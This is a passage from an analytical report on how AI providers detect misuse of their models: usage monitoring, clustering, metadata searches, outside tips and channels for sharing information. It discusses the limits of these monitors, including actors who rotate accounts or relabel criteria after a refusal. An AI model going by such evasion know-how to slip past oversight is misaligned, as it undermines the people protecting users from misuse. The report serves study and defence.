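A provider can also group conversations by user instead of by topic. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to monitor computer use. In the paper's example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, but a long series of clicks may look different.

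The system first uses a model to compress each interaction into a few hundred tokens that record what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can then read them together and write a report on the user's overall activity. The report assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support it. A human reviewer who agrees that the report suggests misuse then reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

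Human raters judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues give no such figures for the second stage, which involves more inference, though they found its reports highly reliable in practice. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, though its instructions had not specifically described such attempts. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse it had found was limited advertising spam, so its early success did not come against very capable opponents. Anthropic was already extending the method to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

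A report on the Malian consultant's account would have shown the call records, the voice matching and the missing warrant requirement together. Reports on single accounts are less effective against someone who uses many, such as the fake-news producer in Bangladesh who rotated through 29, since each report would cover only a fraction of the work. Clustering by topic suits that case better, because the producer's program always asked for the same batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, whichever account it used.

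### Searches that start from a suspicion

Analysts can start with the people or institutions behind an account. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both beneficial and harmful use. A connection to such an institution is therefore a reason to look at an account but weak evidence of misuse.

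The search still used analysts' time efficiently. Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 efforts deserved a closer look, but if five did, for example, analysts would have found one for every seven they examined. With a first-stage classifier, the rate might be about one in a hundred. However, such a search misses anyone whose institution the provider has not thought of or cannot identify.

Other searches begin with a type of harm. Anthropic attributes four of its September cases to "internal investigations into suspected weapons development". One was the rocket group in northern Yemen. The others involved a Chinese anti-torpedo system, a Russian swarm of attack drones, and Chinese software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The phrase indicates that Anthropic investigated these cases itself, but not what made it suspicious, which could have been a classifier's flag, a cluster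 or an outside tip.

Analysts can also use context that software might miss. Partway through the radar-jamming project, the user changed the simulation's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and missile batteries. That change, along with account data and flagged content that pointed to Chinese military research institutions, made it hard to see the project as an academic exercise. In the drone case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. A summary of any of those eight would have looked innocent, and they were relevant only because of their connection to the ninth.

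A search can also start from a region. During ongoing investigations into influence operations, Anthropic found an account that it traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. It was far larger than most operations but used a single Claude account, so a rule that discards clusters with few accounts could have hidden it as easily as it could have hidden the Malian consultant.

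### Tracing model copying to companies

Analysts face a different problem when an operation uses thousands of accounts, because they must work out who controls them. This happens with illicit distillation, in which a company covertly collects a model's answers on a large scale to train its own. Anthropic says it has disrupted such campaigns by seven Chinese AI labs since February 2026. Much of the harm falls on Anthropic, but the networks also used stolen payment cards and API keys, and some passed on private data from the labs' own customers.

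The number of requests per account may be of little use for detecting misuse. Over ten days, Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, well within the range of ordinary use.

Anthropic therefore looks at metadata, which is information about an account and its connections rather than the content of its exchanges. It searches for irregular activity that links accounts to proxy networks, which relay traffic to hide its origin. In the largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections as relays, along with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Each of these has innocent uses, but thousands of accounts that combine them are much more suspicious.

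Anthropic then tries to attribute the activity to an organisation instead of banning the accounts one by one, because an investigator who knows which organisation is responsible can look for the next accounts it uses. In the Alibaba case, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

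Metadata can also mislead, because several organisations may use the same proxies. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The content of requests can help to tell the organisations apart, since Alibaba's system added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it competes with the companies it names, and outsiders cannot inspect the account data.

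### What sets the delay

A classifier can flag an exchange within seconds. Clustering takes longer because the pattern has to grow large enough to see, and then someone has to run the analysis:

average time to first signal = time for the pattern to grow + average wait for the next run

Suppose an operation has ten conversations a day, and an analyst notices the pattern as soon as a run contains five of them. Each run includes everything sampled since the operation began. A 1% sample picks up one of the operation's conversations every ten days on average, so collecting five takes about 50 days.

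| Sample | Frequency of runs | Growth of the pattern | Average wait for a run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Every 30 days | 50 days | 15 days | 65 days |
| 1% | Every 7 days | 50 days | 3.5 days | 53.5 days |
| 10% | Every 30 days | 5 days | 15 days | 20 days |

Running the analysis weekly instead of monthly saves less than two weeks, while a sample ten times as large saves 45 days. For a huge operation, more frequent runs would save more time than a larger sample, because the pattern would be visible almost at once and most of the delay would come from waiting for the next run.

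An analyst search needs no minimum number of conversations, but it may have no schedule either. If an analyst searches the past 30 days, the activity in that window is already 15 days old on average, and the work may have started long before the window opened. The larger uncertainty is how long it takes before anyone decides to search. Anthropic could plan its election runs because it knew the election date. It had no such date for conventional weapons, a category of misuse it says it has identified since its November 2025 report. A weapons project that began before anyone was looking could continue until a classifier flagged it, it showed up in a cluster, or an outsider reported it.

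Similar projects may be caught sooner in the future. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It also built automatic detection based on the habits of the Bangladeshi fake-news producer, whom it expects to return with new accounts. Such detectors can react much faster than a search, as long as new actors behave enough like those already found.

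## Receiving an outside tip and tracing it to an account

An outside tip can expose misuse that looks like routine office work. In *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project linked to the research group INPACT, describes a member of a Russian influence network who paid for both products. The report lists media summaries, translations and articles among the tasks such networks give to AI. A provider can find such an account quickly if an outsider identifies its owner.

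### What each informant can see

Other AI companies may see the same actor using a different model. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the operators of a Russian influence campaign had ChatGPT write prompts for videos and tried to use other companies' tools to make the videos, which they then posted on YouTube. OpenAI could therefore see part of the plan, while the company whose tool made a video could see the video itself.

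Messaging and social media platforms see the accounts that deliver the content and the people who receive it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine. The scammers approached them by replying to their social media posts about golf. An AI provider might see only a friendly sentence about golf, but the platform can see one account sending such replies to many strangers.

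Security firms see malware and the machines it has infected. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, told the US House of Representatives about malware that called general-purpose models to write malicious functions on demand. If such malware uses an API key, a security firm that analyses a copy can send the key to the provider, which can look up the customer at once.

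Governments and police can seize a scam centre's computers, obtain bank records and use intelligence work to learn who employs a hacker. They may not be allowed to tell the provider how they know, which makes their tips harder to judge.

Journalists and research groups have sources inside organisations. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) draws on 1,400 pages of leaked documents from Politology, formerly the influence branch of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Documents like these can identify an operation's staff and the articles it paid for, which a provider would not normally know.

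Victims often don't know that AI was involved, although they know what the criminals promised them and where they sent their money. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators had Claude copy an Iranian activist's writing style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then chat with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize AI was involved. Someone in that position would complain to the messaging service or the police, if at all, so an AI provider would hear about it second-hand.

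A provider can connect activity that outsiders see separately. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes an operation that posted short comments on X and placed long articles critical of the United States on Latin American news sites. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said his team could not have linked the two without seeing how the operators used AI.

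### From the tip to the account

The published cases show most of the steps a provider takes with a tip. The provider should first record when the tip arrived and keep the original files, because the tip may be the first signal in the case and its date will matter later.

Next, the provider judges the informant, mainly by how they know about the misuse, whether their earlier claims were correct, and what they stand to gain. A competitor or political opponent may still be right, so a possible motive is a reason to check the tip more carefully, not to discard it. It also matters how easily the provider can check the tip. If an unknown person sends an exact email address, it may be worth running a quick search on it before looking into a general warning from a respected institute.

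An analyst then extracts every identifier in the tip that the provider could compare with its own records.

| Identifier in the tip | Where the provider looks | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Email address or invoice | Registration and billing records | The actor may have other accounts under other details |
| Published text | Stored answers | The actor may have edited or translated it |
| Website domain | Prompts, code and uploaded files | The actor may never have mentioned it to the model |
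| Internet address | Login records | Many people may share it |
| Name of a person or organisation | Account details and exchanges | The name may be common or false |
| Times of posts | Times of exchanges | Many innocent users were active too |

Text can identify an account very precisely. When Anthropic investigated four accounts that supplied Russian state media, it found a post by Sputnik Africa on X that matched Claude's output exactly. Headlines in RIA Novosti, another state outlet, matched with slight variations. Anthropic started with the accounts, but a provider with a tip can start with the published text and make the same comparison. A search for the exact words would find the source of the Sputnik post, while tracing the headlines would require a search that allows small changes.

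The way an actor built a site can help a provider trace its domain to an account. Anthropic traced the French agency LKM's roughly 70 fake news sites to a single deployment (a shared technical setup), and then to one Claude account. A tip about any one of the sites might therefore have been enough to find the operator.

A name in a tip can help identify an account even when the account's registration details are false. Three Iranian state-aligned operators used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. But they repeatedly named their institutions and roles in their conversations with Claude.

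Times are weak identifiers on their own, but a provider can combine them. Suppose a service has a million active accounts, and each has a 5% chance of having used the model in the hour before any given post. If those chances are independent, then:

innocent accounts that match = 1,000,000 × 0.05ᵏ

where k is the number of posts whose times the informant supplies.

| Posts with known times | Innocent accounts that match all of them |
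|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 125 |
| 4 | about 6 |
| 5 | about 0.3 |

With five posting times, the operator's account could be the only match. In practice the provider would need more, because people in the same country tend to be active at the same hours and their accounts would keep matching. The method also fails if the actor schedules posts in advance. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh had a program that queued YouTube videos a month ahead, so the publication times were little help in working out when Claude wrote the scripts.

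A match shows only that an account has some connection with the material. The account of a journalist who pasted a propaganda article into Claude to analyse it will match the text just as well as the account of the propagandist who had Claude write it. The analyst can usually tell the two apart, and so discover the misuse, by checking whether the text first appeared in the user's prompt or in the model's answer, and whether the exchange came before publication.

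The analyst then looks for other accounts that share a payment card, domain or distinctive prompt with the first, and the provider acts against the whole group. Banning the first account right away limits the harm but warns the operator, who may abandon the others before the analyst finds them. A provider can reasonably wait if the operator is writing political posts, but it should ban the account right away if the operator is breaking into a hospital's computers.

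Replying to the informant is worthwhile even after the provider has banned the account. Informants who learn which identifiers helped find the account can send better ones next time, and they may stop sending tips if they hear nothing. Privacy and an unfinished investigation limit what the provider can say, but it can at least confirm that the information was useful.

Finally, the provider can build a detector from the operator's habits, as Anthropic did with the fake-news producer in Bangladesh. If the detector later catches the same operator, that new case counts as internal detection, although the provider would not have had the detector without the tip.

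### What prevents a match

Many tips contain no usable identifier. For example, an undated screenshot of a scam message does not show which company's model wrote it, or whether any model did. The provider can only search for the wording and ask the informant for more information.

The records may also be gone. In the invented case from the first section, misuse began on March 1 and a tip arrived on April 10. If the provider deleted exchanges after 30 days, it would have none from the first ten days of misuse. It could still find and ban the account, but it could no longer tell from the exchanges when the misuse began. For a customer with zero data retention, it might have only billing and login records.

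When access is resold, the account is in the reseller's name, and only the reseller knows which customer sent a request. Stolen API keys cause a similar problem because the provider traces the requests to the company that owns the key rather than the person who used it. In both cases, the provider can stop the traffic but may need help from the reseller or the key's owner to identify who sent it.

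Legal uncertainty can stop a company from sending a tip at all. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and export controls restrict the transfer of certain technical information abroad. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under both. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered to government agencies. He speaks for an organisation that AI companies support, so his request reflects their interests, but a company's lawyers could well advise against sharing while the rules are unclear.

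False reports can also get an innocent person banned. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement that were used to plan the mass reporting of dissidents. The same tactic could work against an AI provider that bans people based on the number of complaints, so providers should ban only on evidence in their own data and treat a hundred identical complaints as possibly coming from one source. Even a search that clears a dissident intrudes on their privacy, because someone at the provider has read their conversations.

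### A Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic

All Eyes on Wagner had obtained invoices for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions from April and May 2026, each for a little over €20. The invoices listed two email addresses and a billing address in Madrid. The investigators identified the subscriber as Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic by checking which other accounts used those addresses. By then, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken control of Politology.

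The investigators sent the information to both companies. OpenAI traced the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, some already inactive, and suspended them. It told the investigators that the users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the country and done open-source research. When All Eyes on Wagner published its article in July, Anthropic had confirmed receipt and said it was investigating, but had not shared any findings.

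Anthropic's findings, published in September, were much more detailed. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, had used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group created and funded. The user told Claude to insert pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and to remove signs that a machine had written the text.

The operator also used Claude to manage the station's staff. Claude wrote contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then scored employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. The operator also used the account to forge documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and to update files on opposition politicians.

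The tip had included a name, an affiliation and an exact way to find the account, and the provider's data showed what the person was doing with it. Neither source could easily have replaced the other, because the invoices contained nothing about forged documents and the subscriber's billing details were unreliable. One OpenAI invoice, for example, was in the name of a man who had been posted to the French embassy in Bangui and whom Politology's media had smeared. Anthropic says the outside reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

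Claude refused at least once, when asked to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. But Anthropic says it first identified the network after the tip, so unless the refusal came later, it had not led anyone to investigate the account. Anthropic has since removed the account and built automatic detectors based on the operation's patterns of activity.

### A Kenyan political campaign

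OpenAI gave Anthropic a tip about "recidivist activity", meaning someone had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban or similar action. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordination in Kenya and found the operator who produced political posts in batches of 50.

Neither company has published the identifiers in the tip. If OpenAI sent an email address or a payment detail, Anthropic could have looked up the account directly. If OpenAI described only the campaign, Anthropic's analysts would have had to search for Kenyan political content. Anthropic's reference to a broader investigation fits the second possibility better but does not rule out the first.

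Anthropic's own data showed how the campaign worked. The operator supplied the subject, the arguments and the hashtags, and Claude turned them into posts of the right length. In several sessions, Claude also added a button that copied all 50 posts at once. Some posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition was breaking apart before the 2027 election.

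The operator's retail promotions ran under a marketing persona called "SHANKI" or "Elkins Marketer". This suggests the political work may have been commissioned, although Anthropic could not identify a client and found no evidence of government involvement. Anthropic judged that the posts had not reached real people outside the network of fake accounts and local influencers. It removed the account and built a detector for the pattern.

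Because of the tip, Anthropic did not have to spot a small campaign among ordinary marketing requests on its own. The tip would have been less useful if the operator had behaved differently on the two services, and Anthropic would not have received it if OpenAI had treated a returning user as its own problem and told nobody.

### The Cambodian scam network

OpenAI says it began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, but does not say what the lead contained. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, so the lead may have contained phone numbers, message texts or reports from recipients.

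OpenAI could see from ChatGPT usage that one network was running several kinds of fraud. Some users posed as gambling platforms that offered fake bonuses. The network often combined its schemes. For example, a scammer might build trust through a dating profile and then suggest an investment in cryptocurrency or gold. The network also made images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. A messaging service might see some of these images but might not know that the same group had made them all.

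Some users also kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Others wrote advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and visas. In a few conversations, users mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but the material was consistent with reports of criminal groups that lure workers to Southeast Asia and force them to commit fraud.

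The investigation began with a lead about scammers and found evidence that some of them might be victims themselves. Banning their accounts protects the people they were trying to defraud but doesn't help anyone locked in a compound, so reporting to the authorities was especially important. After receiving a tip itself, OpenAI says it passed signals on to the authorities and industry partners.

### Standing channels between companies

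Companies can pass on tips faster if they already know whom to contact and what they are allowed to send. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the best-known arrangement for this. In March 2025, the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information.

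The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects the agreement covers. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The list does not mention scams or influence operations. A fraudster with an ordinary subscription who asks ChatGPT to translate love letters does not clearly fit any of the three subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic and WhatsApp's owner Meta all belong to the Forum, but the published accounts of the Kenyan and Cambodian cases do not say that either tip went through it. In both cases, investigators could just as well have contacted each other directly.

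In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has set up legal and technical systems to keep these exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other developers of advanced models. The update does not give the number of reports or say how many led to a ban. *Serious Incident Reporting*, an outside assessment by the Future of Life Institute from November 2025, had said that details of how the arrangement was used were unclear.

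Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* has since reported that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. OpenAI confirmed its part, while the other two and the Forum declined to comment. All three lose money when a competitor copies a model, so they have a strong commercial reason to cooperate. A company gains much less from warning a rival about a scammer, so their cooperation on copying is weak evidence that they share other tips as freely.

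### Channels with governments

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, a set of slides for a US government workshop in May 2026, describes incident reporting as usually running one way, from companies to a government authority, within a set time after the event. Such a report can help another company only if the authority passes it on.

In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a voluntary process for sharing information about AI security. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) recommends a web form that sends reports to the agency through an encrypted channel. CISA then sorts and analyses each report, adds information from other sources and shares the result with partners. The process covers cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems (CISA, 2025), so it suits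 reports of stolen API keys better than reports of romance scams.

President Trump's AI Action Plan also called on the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Cyber Director's office to create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies in other industries have long used such centres to exchange warnings about attacks. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that government and industry were still discussing the AI centre, and that CISA official Nick Andersen knew of no completion date.

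There may have been progress since then. In June, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a security vendor, advised its customers to follow a CISA "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in connection with a new executive order, but did not explain how the clearinghouse works or whether it accepts reports about misuse.

Meserole told Congress that many developers already have voluntary channels with the government, and that strengthening these would be quicker than building new institutions. He also warned that a growing volume of technical information could bury the important signals. His argument for strengthening existing channels is reasonable for companies that have them, but it offers little to a victim, a local police force or a small research group, who may not know whom to contact.

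A public reporting system would have to decide who may report, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers these questions and examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries. Anonymity could protect a worker who reports a scam compound from inside, but an analyst who needs one more identifier to trace the account may have no way to ask for it unless the system allows anonymous replies.

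### Models that anyone can download

Everything so far applies only when a company runs the model and has some record of its use. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Most models from Chinese labs are available this way, according to Hindustan Times. When people run a model themselves, their exchanges with it never pass through the developer's systems, so the developer has nothing to classify, cluster or search.

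Outsiders are therefore almost the only people who can discover this misuse. A platform may find the fake accounts, a security firm may find the malware, or police may seize a computer with the model still on it. The seized computer would be the best evidence, because text alone seldom proves which model wrote it.

There are two partial exceptions. Some people use a downloadable model through a hosting company, which is then a provider with its own usage data. Others combine a downloadable model with one that a company hosts. The surveillance platform in Mali ran on local models, but its developer designed it with Claude, so Anthropic could see the plans.

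A developer can also do much less about a tip when the model has been downloaded. It cannot match the tip to an account, ban the user or withdraw the copy. It can change the next version, though the user may keep the old one. The practical response falls to whoever controls something else the user needs, such as a social media account, a server or a bank account, so an informant should write to them first.

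Model copying could make this problem larger. According to Meserole, a developer who trains a new model on a stronger model's answers can copy the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then publishes the weights, criminals can use the copy without any provider interrupting them. Counts of the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic ban don't measure how much misuse has already moved to such models.

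## Counting which source found each published case

Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports that describe dozens of operations they have stopped. When a report says how the provider found each operation, readers can count how many began with a tip. Anthropic's September 2026 collection suits this kind of count because its chapter on influence operations explains how the company found each of nine cases. Two began with tips, and Anthropic attributes the other seven to its own detections or investigations. In most other published cases, neither company names a source, so a count across more reports would leave most cases unclassified.

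### How to code a threat report

Coding a report means sorting its cases into categories to count them. Each case gets one row, with columns for the provider, the report date, the case name, the report's exact wording about how the provider found it, and a category. Copying the exact wording takes time, but it lets someone else check the category, or recount under different rules, without rereading the report.

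A case counts as internal if the provider credits its own detection systems, staff or investigations with finding it. It counts as a tip if the provider says that outside information prompted it to investigate. It counts as mixed if the provider describes separate first signals from inside and outside, such as a tip that arrived while an analyst was already checking a classifier's flag on the same account. All other cases count as "not stated".

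Many coding mistakes come from reading too much into verbs. Anthropic writes that it "detected and banned" the account of a Chinese writer who gathered information on microwave weapons, and that it "discovered" the bird flu researcher. Anthropic could have used either verb whether its own monitoring or an outside tip led it to the account, so both cases belong under "not stated".

A provider's general description of its methods doesn't show how it found an individual case either. Anthropic's metadata searches for illicit distillation may have found all seven Chinese labs in its report, but Anthropic doesn't say so for any particular lab, and someone else could have noticed first. One of the seven, Zhipu, also attacked another US company's leading model, and that company might have warned Anthropic. All seven therefore stay under "not stated".

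The coder also has to decide what counts as one case. Anthropic groups the four accounts that supplied Russian state media into one case, although it also calls them four operations, and groups three Iranian institutions into another. Splitting both would raise the number of influence cases from nine to 14, so the two found through tips would make up 14% of the total instead of 22%. A simple rule is to follow the provider's own labels. Anthropic gives most of the groups it investigates a tracking number, so each number gets a row. The five biology case studies have no numbers, but each still gets a row. SenseTime and MiniMax, two of the Chinese labs, share a heading but have separate numbers, so they get a row each.

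The coder should choose which reports to include before looking at how the provider found the cases. For example, adding OpenAI's separate post on the Cambodian scam network because the source of that case is known would raise the share of cases found through tips.

### The nine influence operations

All but one of the nine operations have already appeared as examples. In the remaining one, a single actor used Claude to help run about 300 fake influencer accounts in a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. The actor also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and neither speech mentioned the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence. The network that imitated an Iranian activist on Telegram appears in the table under the MEK, the exiled Iranian opposition movement that Anthropic linked it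 to.

| Operation | Anthropic's words on discovery | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | "following a tip from the INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner" | Tip |
| Kenya | "Based on a tip shared by OpenAI" | Tip |
| Malaysia | "through our internal detections" | Internal |
| Russian state media | "through our internal detections" | Internal |
| Iranian state institutions | "through our internal investigations" | Internal |
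| Bangladesh | "as part of our internal investigations" | Internal |
| MEK-aligned network | "as part of our internal investigations" | Internal |
| UAE | "as part of our internal investigations" | Internal |
| LKM, the French agency | "through ongoing investigations into influence operations in the region" | Internal |

Two tips in nine cases is 22%. With so few cases, chance alone could have moved that figure a long way. The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range from −5% to 49%, which cannot be right because a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

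interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (2/9), n is the number of cases (9), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Even if the nine cases were a random sample of the influence operations that Anthropic finds, the interval for the true share found through tips would be wide, from about 6% to 55%. But Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel, and the interval doesn't account for that choice.

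The categories are also less certain than they look in the table. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic says that it "conducted an internal investigation" after hearing from OpenAI. The case counts as a tip because the tip came first. But the phrase, already ambiguous in the weapons cases, can therefore describe work prompted by an outsider. Anthropic uses almost the same phrase for the Iranian, Bangladeshi, MEK and UAE cases.

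It is reasonable to code those four as internal, although this is an inference from the lack of any reported tip. Anthropic named the informants in the Kenyan and Central African cases, and it says that each case in the chapter explains how it found the activity and who else contributed. If a tip had started the Bangladeshi investigation, we would expect the chapter to mention it.

The evidence for internal detection is weaker still in the LKM case. Anthropic reports that it detected signs of coordination when the agency's fake news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. If those articles led investigators to the Claude account, the first signal came from the open web rather than Anthropic's usage data, though nobody tipped the company off. Counting the case as an outside discovery would raise the outside share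 to 33%.

Only the Malaysian and Russian cases explicitly mention internal detection. If outside leads had started all five investigations, seven of the nine cases (78%) would have begun outside the company. That is unlikely, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

The count also gives every case equal weight. Anthropic rated eight of the nine on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content has spread, from Category One (a single community on one platform) to Category Six. The Central African operation got the highest rating of the eight, Category Four, because a radio station broadcast its material every day. The Kenyan operation got the lowest, Category One. The two tips led to the widest and the narrowest of these operations. This may be because of who sent them, though two cases are too few to test that explanation. All Eyes on Wagner studies organisations that are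 already active, while OpenAI could see an operator producing posts before many people had read them.

### The other published cases

Outside the chapter on influence operations, Anthropic describes 35 more cases and says how it found five of them. Four are weapons projects that it attributes to internal investigations. The fifth is the chikungunya grant, which began with a classifier's block and is the only one of the 35 for which Anthropic names the signal that started the case.

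OpenAI's February 2026 report has seven cases, excluding a general introduction to romance scams that its table of contents lists as a case study. OpenAI gives a source for only one, an operation it calls "No Bell", which it began investigating after a lead from Meta. In this operation, a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles and social media posts about African politics that praised Russia and criticised the United States and its allies. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists.

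Some of the user's posts appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets. A few of these Pages listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine, so Meta had its own evidence against the operation, and it banned the Pages. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four because news sites had published the articles.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) adds two cases, both probably from China. One group of accounts wrote posts that blamed data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI does not say how it found either group. The report also describes accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. These accounts are not in the table because none appears to have posted text from OpenAI's models.

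The X accounts show why a coder should not guess at a source. They repeatedly interacted with accounts that posted material from the tariff campaign. OpenAI had an obvious reason to investigate people who were spreading lies about it, and could have found the ChatGPT users that way. But the report is equally consistent with OpenAI finding the ChatGPT users first and the X accounts afterwards.

| Report and type of misuse | Cases | Internal | Tip | Mixed | Not stated |
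|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026: influence operations | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Biology | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cyber operations | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Scams | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Illicit distillation | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| **Anthropic total** | **44** | **12** | **2** | **0** | **30** |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
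| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **OpenAI total** | **9** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **8** |

The two companies give no source for 38 of the 53 cases (72%). Among the cases with a stated source, tips account for 14% at Anthropic (two of 14) and 100% at OpenAI (one of one). OpenAI's figure reflects a single case, in which it credited Meta for a lead. It gave no source for its other cases, so the figure doesn't show that it depends entirely on tips.

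A safer method is to calculate the lowest and highest shares that the blanks allow:

lowest share = tips / all cases

highest share = (tips + not stated) / all cases

The share of published cases that began with outside tips is between 5% and 73% for Anthropic and between 11% and 100% for OpenAI. These ranges are too wide to show which company relies more on outsiders, or whether either relies on them for most of its cases. They also depend on taking every stated category at face value. If the nine cases that Anthropic attributes to investigations could also have begun with tips, its upper limit rises to 93%.

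The truth is probably nearer the low end. Crediting a partner costs a provider little and encourages more tips, so many of the blanks are likely to be cases that the company found by itself. But several of them involve activity that outsiders also knew about:

- Anthropic banned a Russian espionage group that tampered with hotel Wi-Fi networks in order to infect guests' devices. Microsoft published a report on the same method in July 2026.
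- OpenAI banned scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings about the scam.
- In October 2025, OpenAI described Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with a report by the security firm Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions.

In each case, the outside report could have led the provider to the account, or the provider could have found the account first and come across the report while investigating. Even a precise match doesn't show which came first. For example, OpenAI found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. An analyst could have seen the address in a security firm's report and searched the registration records for it, or could have already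 suspected the account and found the report by searching for the address online.

### How providers' choices affect the count

A provider sometimes has good reason not to publish its source. A government agency may share intelligence on condition that nobody mentions it, and a worker inside a scam compound may need to stay anonymous. Anthropic already withholds the institutions and countries in its biology cases because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. A provider protecting an informant in the same way could truthfully write that it had "identified" an account, and a coder would record the case as "not stated". The provider might also be able to write truthfully that an internal investigation had found the account, and the coder would then record the case as internal.

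A provider's choice of which cases to publish can distort the count even if it reports the source of each one correctly. Suppose a provider handles 200 cases in a year and 80 of them, or 40%, began with tips. If it publishes 5% of the cases that began with tips and 15% of the internal ones, readers see four tips among 22 cases, or 18%. If it reverses those percentages, they see 12 tips among 18 cases, or 67%. In both versions, readers cannot work out the true 40% from the published cases.

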